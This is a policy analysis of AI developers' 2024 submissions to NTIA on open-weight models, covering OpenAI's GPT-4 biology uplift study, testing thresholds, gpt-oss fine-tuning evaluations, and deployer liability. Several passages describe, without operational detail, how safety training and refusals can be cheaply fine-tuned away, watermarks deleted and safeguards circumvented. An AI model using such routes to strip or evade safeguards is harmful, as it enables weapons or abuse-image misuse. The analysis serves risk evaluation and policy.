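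That test is very hard to pass with only 25 people in each group. At the ordinary 5% level, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. At 0.1%, the effect must be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance, which means the average GPT-4 user would have to outscore nearly nine in ten of the people who had only the internet. OpenAI listed limited statistical power among the study's weaknesses and said the study could detect only very large effects.

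In a footnote, OpenAI added that the gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and so made no correction for multiple comparisons. Total accuracy is a natural main measure, and if OpenAI had committed to it beforehand, it could have reported a significant result from the same data. Choosing it afterwards would have been bad practice, so the footnote does not prove that GPT-4 helped, but it shows how much the headline result depended on how OpenAI set up the analysis.

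OpenAI also compared how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. When OpenAI added up each expert's scores above the threshold, it called the effects moderately large.

### "No significant marginal risk"

The phrase OpenAI gave NTIA does not appear in the study. In the study, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive, and that GPT-4 without refusals may improve experts' access to information about biological threats. OpenAI also called for much more research.

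The study's result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. That is only weak evidence that the risk is insignificant in the ordinary sense of being small, because a small study can easily miss an effect that matters.

OpenAI itself argued that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false positives, such as declaring a useless drug effective, but that a false negative can do much more harm in a test meant to warn of danger. It also admitted that it did not know how much uplift would be dangerous. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the statistical correction soon after publication and found the results far more worrying than OpenAI's summary suggested.

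OpenAI also did not test novices with an unrestricted model, the case NTIA most needed to know about for open weights. Only the experts had the version without refusals, so it is unclear whether they gained more than the students because of their expertise or because of the absence of refusals. A rough text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 and 1% of the experts', and some students spent considerable time trying to get round the safeguards.

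Other limitations also suggest a higher risk than the study measured. Participants worked alone, and their version of GPT-4 had no access to browsing or data analysis tools. The five-hour time limit probably mattered less, because only two people failed to finish. Some limitations suggest a lower risk. The students were older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, and writing a good answer is not the same as making a weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that later worked with OpenAI on tests of this kind, also noted that the earlier experiments had covered written tasks.

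While designing the study, OpenAI found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice were already easy to find online, yet biological attacks remained rare. A lack of laboratory access and practical skill is therefore more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. This is the best evidence that the risk is low, better than the significance tests, although a model that could guide someone through laboratory work would weaken it.

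OpenAI's assessment changed as its models improved. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biology, with particular concern about people with little or no scientific training. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution, 16 months after it told NTIA that its best models were not especially risky.

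### Which models to test

OpenAI proposed that developers assess the catastrophic risks of highly capable models that cost "on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more", and put safeguards in place before release if the risk was high. It argued that these models would probably be the most capable and that testing them would cost a small fraction of what it cost to develop them. The same duty would apply whether a model was released through an API or as open weights.

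OpenAI thought that nobody should expect such tests for cheaper models. The tests might use up much of a small developer's budget and discourage competition, and these models seemed much less likely to be dangerous, even allowing for progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's own study supports the concern about cost, since it needed 100 vetted participants, specialist graders and a secure site, and OpenAI found it expensive.

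OpenAI's threshold was very high for 2024. NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million, so even OpenAI's best model on the market may have fallen below it. Llama 2, at an estimated $6 million, was far below it. OpenAI's proposal would therefore have exempted almost every open developer that answered NTIA. This may explain why OpenAI, which sells closed models, could make the proposal without provoking a dispute over openness.

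A developer knows roughly what it has spent before it runs any evaluation, which gives cost a practical advantage over a test score. But OpenAI did not say which costs count. A total that includes salaries, failed experiments and chip purchases may be several times the cost of the final training run. Cost is also a worse measure than computing power in one respect, because prices fall over time. As computing gets cheaper and better methods reduce the amount a developer needs, a fixed dollar threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. OpenAI asked for flexible government policy but did not suggest how to adjust this threshold.

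Specialised models also posed a problem. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA about Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences with only 7 billion parameters. A model of that size costs far less than hundreds of millions of dollars, yet models that design biological sequences are among those that most worry biosecurity experts. Giving every model a cheap first test, and running expensive studies only where the results are worrying, would fit the risk better than a single exemption. Microsoft had mentioned a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that could serve as the first test.

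OpenAI limited its proposal to catastrophic risks. It did not discuss sexual images of real people, which Hugging Face had called the most pressing harm. People were already making these images with small, cheap models.

### Testing a model the way an attacker would change it

OpenAI thought that before an open release, developers should test "a reasonable range" of the changes an attacker could feasibly make to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning.

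Google said it had done the same with Gemma, and NTIA collected evidence of why this testing is necessary. One group of researchers removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while preserving its performance.

Fine-tuning can also add abilities that a developer has left out. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapy uses them, so this was not a harmful use. The Johns Hopkins centre rightly concluded that a developer who leaves out a dangerous ability cannot ensure it stays out once the weights are public.

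In a serious test, the developer would remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on relevant technical data, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and then compare the result with what people could already do. OpenAI said it had done some testing of this kind in its biology study, but that is only partly right. The version of GPT-4 it gave the experts did not refuse requests, but OpenAI had switched off the tools and did not report training the model further on biological data. An attacker with GPT-4's weights could have done that training and added tools.

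OpenAI also did not define "reasonable". Its meaning depends on whether the developer imagines a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars or a state with its own AI laboratory, and on how much margin the developer leaves for the later improvements that Google had warned about.

### Preparing society for models that cannot be controlled

If a developer finds a severe risk in a model whose safeguards users can remove, the remaining protection has to come from outside the model. OpenAI called this increasing the resilience of the environment into which the developer releases the model.

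OpenAI suggested that companies running critical infrastructure could get early access to a new model and use it to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. It had funded some early projects through a cybersecurity grant programme. For biological threats, it pointed to measures unrelated to AI. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders more effectively for dangerous sequences, as Biden's executive order had called for, and public health systems could detect new outbreaks sooner.

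OpenAI thought this work was necessary whatever any one company decided, because the abilities of the best models would eventually spread widely. Meta had used a similar forecast to argue against restrictions, but OpenAI made better use of it by arguing for preparation.

OpenAI compared this to responsible disclosure in software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Similarly, a developer that found a severe risk could notify the people responsible for defence, or offer the model only through an API for a time, before a wider release.

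The comparison with disclosing software flaws works well for many cyber risks but less well for biological ones. A software company can often write a fix within weeks. Building a system to detect outbreaks takes years and public money, and the model developer cannot make that happen. Security researchers also usually set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. OpenAI proposed no deadline and did not say who would decide that society was ready. Without those details, a company could cite resilience to justify delaying a release indefinitely or releasing a model too early.

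GitHub also relied on societal resilience, but it expected defences to improve in response to misuse, whereas OpenAI wanted defenders to have the model first. OpenAI's approach is safer because defences can improve without anyone suffering an attack.

OpenAI has since turned the idea into programmes. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out five lines of work, including trusted access for defenders, faster development of medical countermeasures, and earlier warning systems. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers selected developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to build tools for tasks such as outbreak detection and screening. Both depend on OpenAI's control over access, because the company could not give a vaccine developer a model that it withholds from others if the weights were public. The programmes may make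 society more resilient, but they also give OpenAI another reason to keep its strongest biological models closed.

### What OpenAI wanted from government

OpenAI asked for much less than Microsoft, which had suggested that the government might license models with weapons-related abilities. OpenAI described the science of evaluating AI risks as young and said it was still working out many details of its own framework. It wanted the government to bring together specialists in offensive hacking, critical infrastructure and AI to agree on the most important cyber threats, and to build realistic environments for testing whether models increase them. It also supported the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute.

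Agencies know things about real attackers that a company does not, so this was a sensible division of work. But OpenAI left every decision after the tests to the developer. It said that developers "should" assess expensive models and "should" reduce high risks, but it proposed no penalty for those that did not. A competitor could agree with OpenAI's whole submission and still publish a dangerous model without breaking any rule. OpenAI's own framework was a company policy that it could rewrite.

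### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had an opportunity to apply its advice in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had delayed the release in July to run more safety tests. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, well within the size range in Biden's rescinded executive order. OpenAI released both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which, unlike the Llama 2 and Gemma licences, does not list forbidden uses.

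OpenAI's researchers then followed the submission's recommendation. They trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges using tools. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed o3 model and other developers' open models.

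The modified model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. In biology, it scored slightly higher than existing open models on some tests, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance what people could already do with open weights. OpenAI concluded that even a capable attacker could not bring gpt-oss to the High level, and released the model. Outside experts had reviewed the method before release, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions.

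This was a far better test than the 2024 study for deciding on an open release. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its result is a reasonable estimate of what attackers could achieve with the methods of the time. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can also fine-tune gpt-oss and see whether OpenAI missed something, which is impossible with o3.

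The test is open to two serious objections. It covered only biology and hacking, and OpenAI could not test methods that others would invent later. Because the test compares a model with existing open models, each developer may also publish one only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the increases can add up in the way Google had warned about. OpenAI's fixed High threshold limits this problem if the company is willing to keep it where it is, because a model that crosses it should not be published however small the increase.

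The release also undermined OpenAI's cost threshold. According to OpenAI's model card, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, less than the estimate for Llama 2. This excludes research, staff and the stronger models OpenAI had already built, but the training run itself cost far less than "hundreds of millions". Under the standard OpenAI had proposed to NTIA, it arguably would not have been expected to test gpt-oss for catastrophic risks. OpenAI was right to test it anyway, and an equally cheap model from a less careful developer would need the same tests.

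### Anthropic's policy and later remarks

Like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made precautions depend on what a model could do. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously.

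The policy's security rules in practice ruled out open release of Anthropic's own level 3 models, because Anthropic promised to protect their weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. The policy did not address what the law should require of Meta or anyone else, and it cannot substitute for an answer to NTIA. Anthropic first applied its level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

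In a 2025 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the question of whether a competitor's model was open a "red herring" and said he cared whether the model was good. He argued that open weights do not bring the benefits of open-source software, because people cannot read weights as they can read code. He also argued that someone still has to pay to run a large model on cloud computers.

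He was talking mainly about competition, and he has a point there, since a free model can still be expensive to use. His argument would be much weaker if applied to safety, because people can fine-tune away a model's refusals without understanding its weights. The cost of running a large model limits who can misuse it in private, and cloud companies can monitor their customers, but hardware and models are both becoming more efficient. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, can run without a cloud company's servers.

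## Stability AI, EleutherAI, IBM and Databricks: the case from smaller and business-focused developers

OpenAI could shut out state hackers because every request to its models passed through its own servers. Many hospitals, banks and researchers do not want an AI company to see their work in that way, and Stability AI and EleutherAI both cited such users in arguing for open weights.

Stability AI, best known for its Stable Diffusion image models, had also published language, video and 3D models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had released the language models GPT-J and Pythia along with their training data. IBM and NASA had built the satellite-image model that Meta cited, but IBM did not publish the weights of its Granite programming models until May 2024. Databricks had released Dolly, a small language model built on Pythia, and launched a much larger one, DBRX, on 27 March, the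 day the comment period closed (Databricks, 2024).

Stability AI sets out its full case in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The Open Source Initiative's digest summarises the other three submissions in a few sentences each, giving their conclusions but not their evidence.

### Research that needs the training data

Hugging Face told NTIA that researchers need weights to measure a model's energy use or find out what it has memorised. According to the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI said outsiders should also be able to study a model's internal behaviour while it is in use, and to examine its training process, especially the data, for signs that the model is unsafe for a particular purpose.

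Pythia, a family of language models in eight sizes, shows what this makes possible. EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in its training, along with the training data in the order the model read it. In a 2023 experiment, the group's researchers went back to a late snapshot, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data, and finished training again from there. The new models scored lower on tests of gender bias, and the researchers could attribute the difference to the data because they had changed nothing else. Nobody outside Meta could run this experiment on Llama 2, because Meta published the weights but not the data.

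Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said in a statement on Senator Schumer's website that anyone can search the training data of EleutherAI's models, so writers can find out whether their work is in it. In 2023, writers learned that EleutherAI's main dataset contained thousands of pirated books, and a Danish anti-piracy group had the book collection taken offline. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish weights but keep its data private.

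The Stack reports that Databricks said DBRX was trained on 12 trillion tokens of text and code, but would not reveal more about the training data. EleutherAI's argument for full openness is strong, but it offers much less support for models like DBRX.

### Users with confidential data

Stability AI identified two ways that customers of closed models disclose information to the provider. A company that adapts the model to its own work has to hand over its training examples, which may be among its most sensitive records. Once the model is in use, every prompt, uploaded document and answer also passes through the provider. A company that runs an open model on its own machines avoids both disclosures. EleutherAI named medicine, government benefits and personal finance as areas where users need this privacy.

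Stability AI also stressed control. A provider can update a model without telling customers, and the new version may be worse at the one task a customer relies on. The provider can also raise prices or change its terms. Dane O'Connor, the founder of a technology firm in New York, told Stability AI that he used open models in key parts of his product because he could not build a business that depended entirely on a third party.

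As evidence of demand, Stability AI cited a 2023 survey in which more than a third of firms called sharing proprietary data a major obstacle to using language models. The survey came from Predibase, which had an interest in the result because it sold tools for adapting open models. Closed providers were also starting to promise business customers not to train on their data. That promise may be enough for many firms, but a hospital would have to trust it, whereas it could inspect its own network if it ran an open model there.

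Users who want privacy need the weights on their own machines, but the weights need not be public. A developer could license its weights to a bank under a contract that forbids sharing them. Small customers would find such a contract harder to get because they have little bargaining power. Chris Watkins, who runs a technology consultancy in Georgia, told Stability AI that without open models he would have to buy the service from a large corporation at a high price. The confidentiality argument is therefore strongest for small organisations, and for models small enough for them to run. DBRX has 132 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary office computer, so many users would need to rent servers from a company such as Databricks.

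### Competition and the lag behind closed models

Stability AI was the only one of the developers to count how many people were building on open models. It analysed 78,493 modified versions of 18 popular model families on Hugging Face, up to February 2024. These are five of the ten families it listed:

| Original model | Outside developers who released versions | Versions | Downloads of those versions |
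|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 11,577 | 44,395 | 237.6 million |
| T5 (Google) | 3,648 | 13,547 | 7.5 million |
| Llama (Meta) | 4,560 | 12,132 | 11.6 million |
| SDXL (Stability AI) | 1,417 | 2,036 | 0.9 million |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 160 | 637 | 0.1 million |

BERT, a 2018 model that mainly analyses text instead of writing it, accounts for about nine in ten of the downloads across the ten families, and nobody was proposing to restrict it. The Llama figures are better evidence, since more than 4,500 developers had published their own versions within a year of the first model. But the count does not separate useful versions from harmful ones.

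Databricks also presented DBRX as a way for companies to stop relying on a few closed models, but the model's licence limits competition. According to Hackster's *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM*, the licence bars users from improving any other large language model with DBRX or its output, and requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. GitHub had objected to similar terms in Llama 2.

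Stability AI also gave figures for the lag between closed and open models that NTIA had asked about, which Meta and Hugging Face had not done. It estimated that EleutherAI's GPT-J took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, while Llama 2 took about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. For image generators, it put the lag between OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion at four months.

Stability AI's figure of eight months is plausible, but the trend it describes is not. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full within nine months of announcing it, so GPT-J was not the first open model of that quality. Stability AI also left out GPT-4, which no open model had matched after a year, so the current lag was longer than eight months and still growing.

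### What restrictions would cost

EleutherAI told NTIA that restricting open weights would have serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. As an example of the drawbacks, Stability AI cited a proposal by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, to require a licence for any model scoring 70% or more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with criminal penalties for developers who did not obtain one. Stability AI estimated that this would have covered about 250 open models. A knowledge test is a poor measure of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so the proposal would have burdened many harmless projects.

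Stability AI also argued that a licensing rule might violate the First Amendment. It cited *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a mathematician challenged the export rules on encryption software, and quoted the 1999 appeal ruling in his favour. This is stronger support than Meta's claim that the government had treated software as protected speech. But the appeal court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, so the passage is not binding. The judges also reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and this is harder to apply to model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

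IBM asked NTIA to preserve open innovation for the sake of safety, national competitiveness and wider access to AI. It made the economic argument more fully a year later, in its submission on the White House's AI Action Plan. IBM (2025) argued that openness strengthens the domestic economy, which in turn pays for national security, whereas Meta had warned that foreign models would replace American ones. As with Meta's growth forecasts, it is hard to show how much of the gain depends on open weights rather than on AI in general.

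An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August proposes measuring American leadership by whether an open ecosystem spreads AI to every sector, rather than by whether one frontier model leads the field. This argument has an advantage over Meta's 2024 argument because it does not depend on open models catching up with the best closed ones.

IBM also wrote in 2025 that evidence of risk from open weights was lacking. This was defensible for biological weapons, where the studies by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant effect, but wrong for sexual images.

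### Abusive images made with Stable Diffusion

Nobody had to forecast this harm in 2024. People had been using Stable Diffusion to make pornography of real people since 2022, and NTIA found that open models were already a source of child sexual abuse material. Stability AI acknowledged that image models "may be misused" to make unlawful deepfakes, but it did not discuss what people had already done with its best-known product. It described four layers of protection:

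1. The developer removes unsafe images from the training data and tunes the model before release.
2. Whoever offers the model as a service filters requests and results, and adds invisible watermarks.
3. The law punishes people who misuse the model.
4. Social media and search companies detect harmful images and limit their spread.

Someone who runs the model at home can get past the first two safeguards by fine-tuning it on a set of pictures, as NTIA noted, and by deleting the watermarking that Stability AI included by default in its published code. That leaves the law and the platforms, and platforms can act only once somebody shares an image where they can detect it.

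Stability AI also pointed out that others had released the early versions of Stable Diffusion. A research team at LMU Munich published version 1.0, and the American company Runway published version 1.5, before Stability AI took over sole development in late 2022. But Stability AI also cited an estimate that the whole Stable Diffusion family produced up to 80% of AI-generated images.

Many people kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 even after Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset behind version 1.5 contained links to suspected child abuse images. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on that version unless the models had added safeguards. Runway removed its copy of 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had already uploaded their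 own copies.

Stability AI's most useful contribution was its support for bills that would make it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act did this in May 2025. It covers AI-generated images and requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. The law strengthens the third and fourth layers, but the new offence covers only publishing an image or threatening to, so it does not apply to someone who makes one and keeps it.

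### Duties for whoever deploys a model

The Open Source Initiative reports that Databricks wanted rules for highly capable models to focus on consumer products and high-risk uses, and to put most of the duties on deployers, meaning those who put the models to use. Databricks also thought that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks, and that open weights should be allowed even for frontier models.

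Stability AI explained in more detail why deployers should carry these duties. Different people may train, adapt, distribute and host a model, then build and promote an app that uses it. The original developer may know nothing about the later steps, so Stability AI, like Google, put much of the responsibility on the company that builds the product. It wanted a financial chatbot to meet the same standard whether the model behind it was open or closed, and courts to settle liability under ordinary product law.

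It also gave an early draft of the EU AI Act as an example of a law that ignores these differences. Until the last weeks of negotiation, the draft would have required testing, record-keeping and registration for every model, including one that an independent researcher had fine-tuned and shared. The final text partly exempted open-source developers.

EleutherAI strengthened this argument by saying that open models give people close to the point of use more control over what a model can do. It is fairer to make deployers responsible for a chatbot's safety if they can examine and change the model, which an API often prevents.

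The proposal works well for organisations with money or a reputation to lose. Databricks's high-risk category could cover even a hospital that uses a model only internally, and health regulators already know where to find such hospitals. Rules for deployers could also cover the companies behind "nudifying" apps, which let people without technical skills make fake nude images.

Regulating deployers fails for a man who downloads an image model, fine-tunes it on photographs of a colleague and shows the results to nobody. He has no customers and offers no service, so a rule for consumer products does not apply to him. Congress could define him as a deployer, but he would then have a duty to filter his own requests, and no regulator would know if he ignored it. The same is true of someone who uses a language model at home to write malware. NTIA noted that harms a deployer does not want are easier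 to prevent than harms a deployer intends.

Running a model locally keeps both the hospital's records and the man's images private. A regulator could find private misuse only by monitoring what people run on their own machines, which would end the privacy that Stability AI and EleutherAI praised. Duties on deployers can make legitimate products safer, but they therefore cannot replace criminal law or precautions before release.

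Databricks's proposal, as the digest describes it, gives no duties to people who modify a model and upload the result, or to hosts such as Hugging Face, which can remove harmful versions. Someone who publishes a version of SDXL tuned to produce pornography of a named actress did not train the original and may never run a service. Stability AI counted 1,417 outside developers who had published versions of SDXL.

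This gap matters most for frontier models. If the law relied on deployers alone, nobody would have to test a powerful model before its weights became public, and the people most likely to misuse it would be the hardest to find. Stability AI's method for assessing catastrophic risk could help. Policymakers would estimate a model's risk, subtract the effect of technical and legal protections, decide whether the remaining risk justifies intervention, and then weigh the downsides of restricting the model. For open weights, this works only if they leave out protections that users can remove.

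Stability AI went further on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wrote that a single theft or misuse could be unacceptable, so a rule for these risks might cover any weights without heightened security, including those of closed models. Such a rule would in practice forbid developers to publish the weights of any model it covered, as Microsoft's proposed licences would.

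## Where the developers agreed and where they parted

The table compares what ten developers told NTIA in March 2024. Anthropic is missing because it is unclear whether the company filed. The entries for EleutherAI, IBM and Databricks come from the Open Source Initiative's short digest. A dash means the source gives no position on that point.

| Developer | Meaning of "open" | Risk now | Risk later | Tests before release | Request to government | Main evidence |
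|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A spectrum across weights, data and code | Open release is generally safer | A few advanced models may need limited release first | Yes, in proportion to risk, but none mandatory yet | Few restrictions; NIST standards | BlenderBot fixes; encryption and Huawei |
| Hugging Face | Data, model, and training and deployment methods | Like other software, except for sexual images | — | Voluntary disclosure of repeatable tests | Research funding; transparency rules for commercial products | Its own evaluation research |
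| Microsoft | Availability, separate from licence terms | Judge each release | Weapons-related abilities may need a licence | Suggested for weapons knowledge | Rules on harmful conduct | Studies of open-source software |
| GitHub | Wants shared definitions | Too low to justify restrictions | New kinds of model may need staged release | Public tests with stated criteria | Evidence of marginal risk before any restriction | QLoRA and other research |
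| Google | Weights the public can get | Benefits of many open models outweigh risks | Presumption against publishing the most capable | Yes, with an API period first for the most capable | Limits for the gravest risks | Gemma tests; research on gains after training |
| OpenAI | — | Its best models are not especially risky | Catastrophe neither ruled out nor certain | Yes, for models costing hundreds of millions of dollars | Flexible policy; better tests | State hackers; GPT-4 biology study |
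| Stability AI | Weights that users can run and adapt | Some misuse of image models | One weapons-related misuse could be unacceptable | Assessment of catastrophic risks | Duties on deployers; a law on intimate images | 78,493 adapted models |
| EleutherAI | — | Restrictions would bring little benefit | — | — | No restrictions on open weights | — |
| IBM | — | — | — | — | Protect open innovation | — |
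| Databricks | — | Benefits substantially outweigh marginal risks | Allow open weights even at the frontier | — | Duties on deployers | — |

### Common ground

None of the ten developers asked for an immediate ban on open weights. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that develops no models, called more plainly for prohibition. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to get better at predicting when such models might arrive.

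Most developers also accepted that officials should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) asked for the same comparison. But the developers used different baselines. Meta wanted models compared with both older technology and closed models. OpenAI relied on a study that compared GPT-4 with the internet. Hugging Face said a model adds risk when it opens a new line of attack or makes an attack cheaper, and attackers could not have built a suitable model themselves. Two developers could therefore accept marginal risk as the test and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

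Most developers also wanted NIST and the US AI Safety Institute to build tests, though for different purposes. GitHub wanted the government to have the results as evidence before it restricted anything. Google wanted officials, developers and independent experts to use them to agree on limits. Meta wanted common standards to guide companies' own decisions, and thought it too early to require particular benchmarks. None of them named a score at which the government should stop a release, so they had not agreed on what should happen if a model did badly on the tests.

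### Scrutiny or control

Meta and OpenAI both argued from experience after releasing their models. Outside developers had reported faults in Llama 2 to Meta, and OpenAI had found state-linked hackers among its customers. Both benefits are real, but each company's way of releasing models largely gives up the other's.

Meta added that an attacker who finds a weakness through an API is unlikely to report it, so the company has to discover it alone. Attackers who find a weakness in an open model don't report it either, but open weights help by letting more well-meaning people look for weaknesses.

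Hugging Face gave a better example than Meta did. Researchers had used LLaMA 2 to develop a method for stealing the last layer of a closed model. Because they had LLaMA 2's weights, they could check whether the method worked, and companies could learn about the danger before criminals exploited it. But closed developers gain the most from such a discovery, because they can fix an API for every customer at once. Meta pointed out that fixing the code around an open model is quicker than fixing its weights, but each user still has to install the new code.

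Hugging Face also responded to the claim that APIs keep risks under control. It argued that a company may release a closed product to millions of people before outsiders have examined it, so even a well-controlled risk can do more damage than one in an open model with few users. It said open development gives more people time to question a design while the developer can still change it.

Withers told NTIA that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways. The difference that matters most here is whether the person running the model wants it to be safe, since a hospital will install a correction that a fraudster will not. Meta has the better argument about accidents, and OpenAI has the better argument about deliberate misuse, provided the people it shuts out cannot easily switch to an equally good open model.

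Two sets of figures would do much to settle this. One is the number of serious faults that outsiders found only because they had the weights, and how many users then received a fix. The other is what happened to people after closed developers cut them off, especially how many carried on with an open model. Neither Meta nor OpenAI gave NTIA these figures.

### Present models and future ones

GitHub thought the evidence of harm in 2024 was too weak to justify restrictions. According to the Open Source Initiative, Databricks went further and wanted open weights allowed even for frontier models. Meta warned that rules written before shared standards existed would be redundant at best. Google and Microsoft thought some future models might need much stricter treatment. OpenAI wrote that scholars disagreed about how likely catastrophic risks were and how soon they might come, and that it could neither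 rule them out nor be certain they were imminent.

Evidence that Llama 2 has done little harm is a good reason not to restrict Llama 2. It is evidence about the next model only if dangerous abilities grow gradually enough for today's tests to give warning. Databricks's conclusion about frontier models therefore needs more support than the low marginal risk of existing models. Google's presumption against release also needs more support, because ignorance about future models is not evidence that they will be dangerous.

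Both sides were choosing what to do when the evidence is missing. The case for caution is that a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. The case against is that waiting hurts researchers and small firms that cannot train their own models. The case for caution is much stronger for weapons, where one mistake could kill a great many people, than for most other harms.

Researchers could check how well present results predict future ones by running the same tests under the same conditions on each new generation of models and recording their forecasts before the next generation appears. A run of accurate forecasts would support GitHub's approach, while sudden jumps in the results would support Google's. OpenAI's later High rating for biology is a reason not to rely on reassuring results, although the company applied it only as a precaution.

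The lag between closed and open models also determines how long officials have to act on a warning from a closed model. Withers thought the lag might grow, while Meta said that open models would overtake closed ones. If Meta was right, officials would have little or no time. Meta's forecast weakens its own argument for waiting until standards have matured.

### Where to draw the line for testing

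Hugging Face raised four concerns about any threshold: how robust it is, what it triggers, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether anyone can verify it. The developers' proposals address some of these concerns well and others badly.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to verify from a company's records, and a regulator can know it before release. But better methods let developers achieve the same result with less. Meta and Hugging Face both rejected it as a lasting measure of risk. OpenAI's cost threshold can also be applied before release and also becomes less reliable as methods improve, but it is harder to verify.

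Google and Microsoft emphasised capability, which is closest to what regulators care about. But someone has to test a model's capabilities to find out whether it needs further testing.

Hugging Face wanted legal duties to depend on how people use a model and whether they deploy it for research or commercially. Use is a poor basis for deciding which models to test before release, because a developer that publishes weights does not know what people will do with them, but it works better for deciding what happens afterwards.

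These measures can be combined. Computing power or cost can identify models that need expensive tests from the start, a cheap test can catch dangerous smaller ones, and how a model is used can determine the duties of whoever builds a product on it. No developer proposed this combination in full, but Hugging Face came closest when it warned against relying on any single strict cutoff.

OpenAI and Hugging Face would still have disagreed about small models, but both could have been right because they had different harms in mind. Image models that make fake nudes are small and cheap, while a general-purpose model that could guide someone through making a weapon would probably have been expensive in 2024.

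Researchers could test OpenAI's claim that cheap models are much less dangerous by taking a broad sample of published models, fine-tuning each one for misuse, and recording its abilities, cost and computing power. They could then count how many dangerous models each threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would burden. The example of the genetic model Evo suggests that a cost threshold would do badly in biology.

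### Developers or deployers

Meta distinguished between providers who train a model, downstream developers who adapt it, deployers who put it to use, and end users. It wanted the law to spread responsibility among all four, with a focus on end use. Databricks, Stability AI, Google, Microsoft and GitHub also wanted much of the burden to fall on deployers or the companies that build products. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted the developers of the most expensive models to test them and reduce serious risks. Hugging Face wanted safety requirements in both development and deployment.

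In a passage about copyright, Meta compared generative models with the printing press and the camera, and argued that people are responsible for how they use a tool. The comparison fits plagiarism better than weapons, because a model, unlike a camera, can teach its user chemistry. Hugging Face noted that developers choose the training data, including whether it covers high-risk topics such as nuclear devices.

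Responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. For most product faults that is the company that builds the product, but for a flaw already in the weights it is the model's developer, because few deployers can afford to retrain a model. It is also wasteful to expect a hundred companies building on the same model to each find and repair the same flaw.

Better records of real incidents would show how often each case arises. Investigators would need to know whether a harm came from the original model, a later adaptation, the product's design, or deliberate misuse. Hugging Face wanted AI systems to have a "bill of materials", like the component lists software companies can already publish, that names the exact foundation model inside. If the same fault then appeared in many products built on one model, that would point to the model's developer. The list would not help with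 cases where people misuse a model at home.

### Andreessen Horowitz's charge

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models and of calls to treat them differently from closed models, according to the Open Source Initiative. It was especially suspicious of such claims from AI companies that wanted to insulate themselves from competition. The firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, took the same side publicly in *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*.

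Some evidence supports this charge. OpenAI gave revenue as one reason for offering GPT-3 only through an API. The leaked Google memo shows that at least one senior engineer saw open models as a commercial threat. Google's proposal of a long API period before open release fits the charge best, because it would have cost Google much less than it would have cost its smaller rivals.

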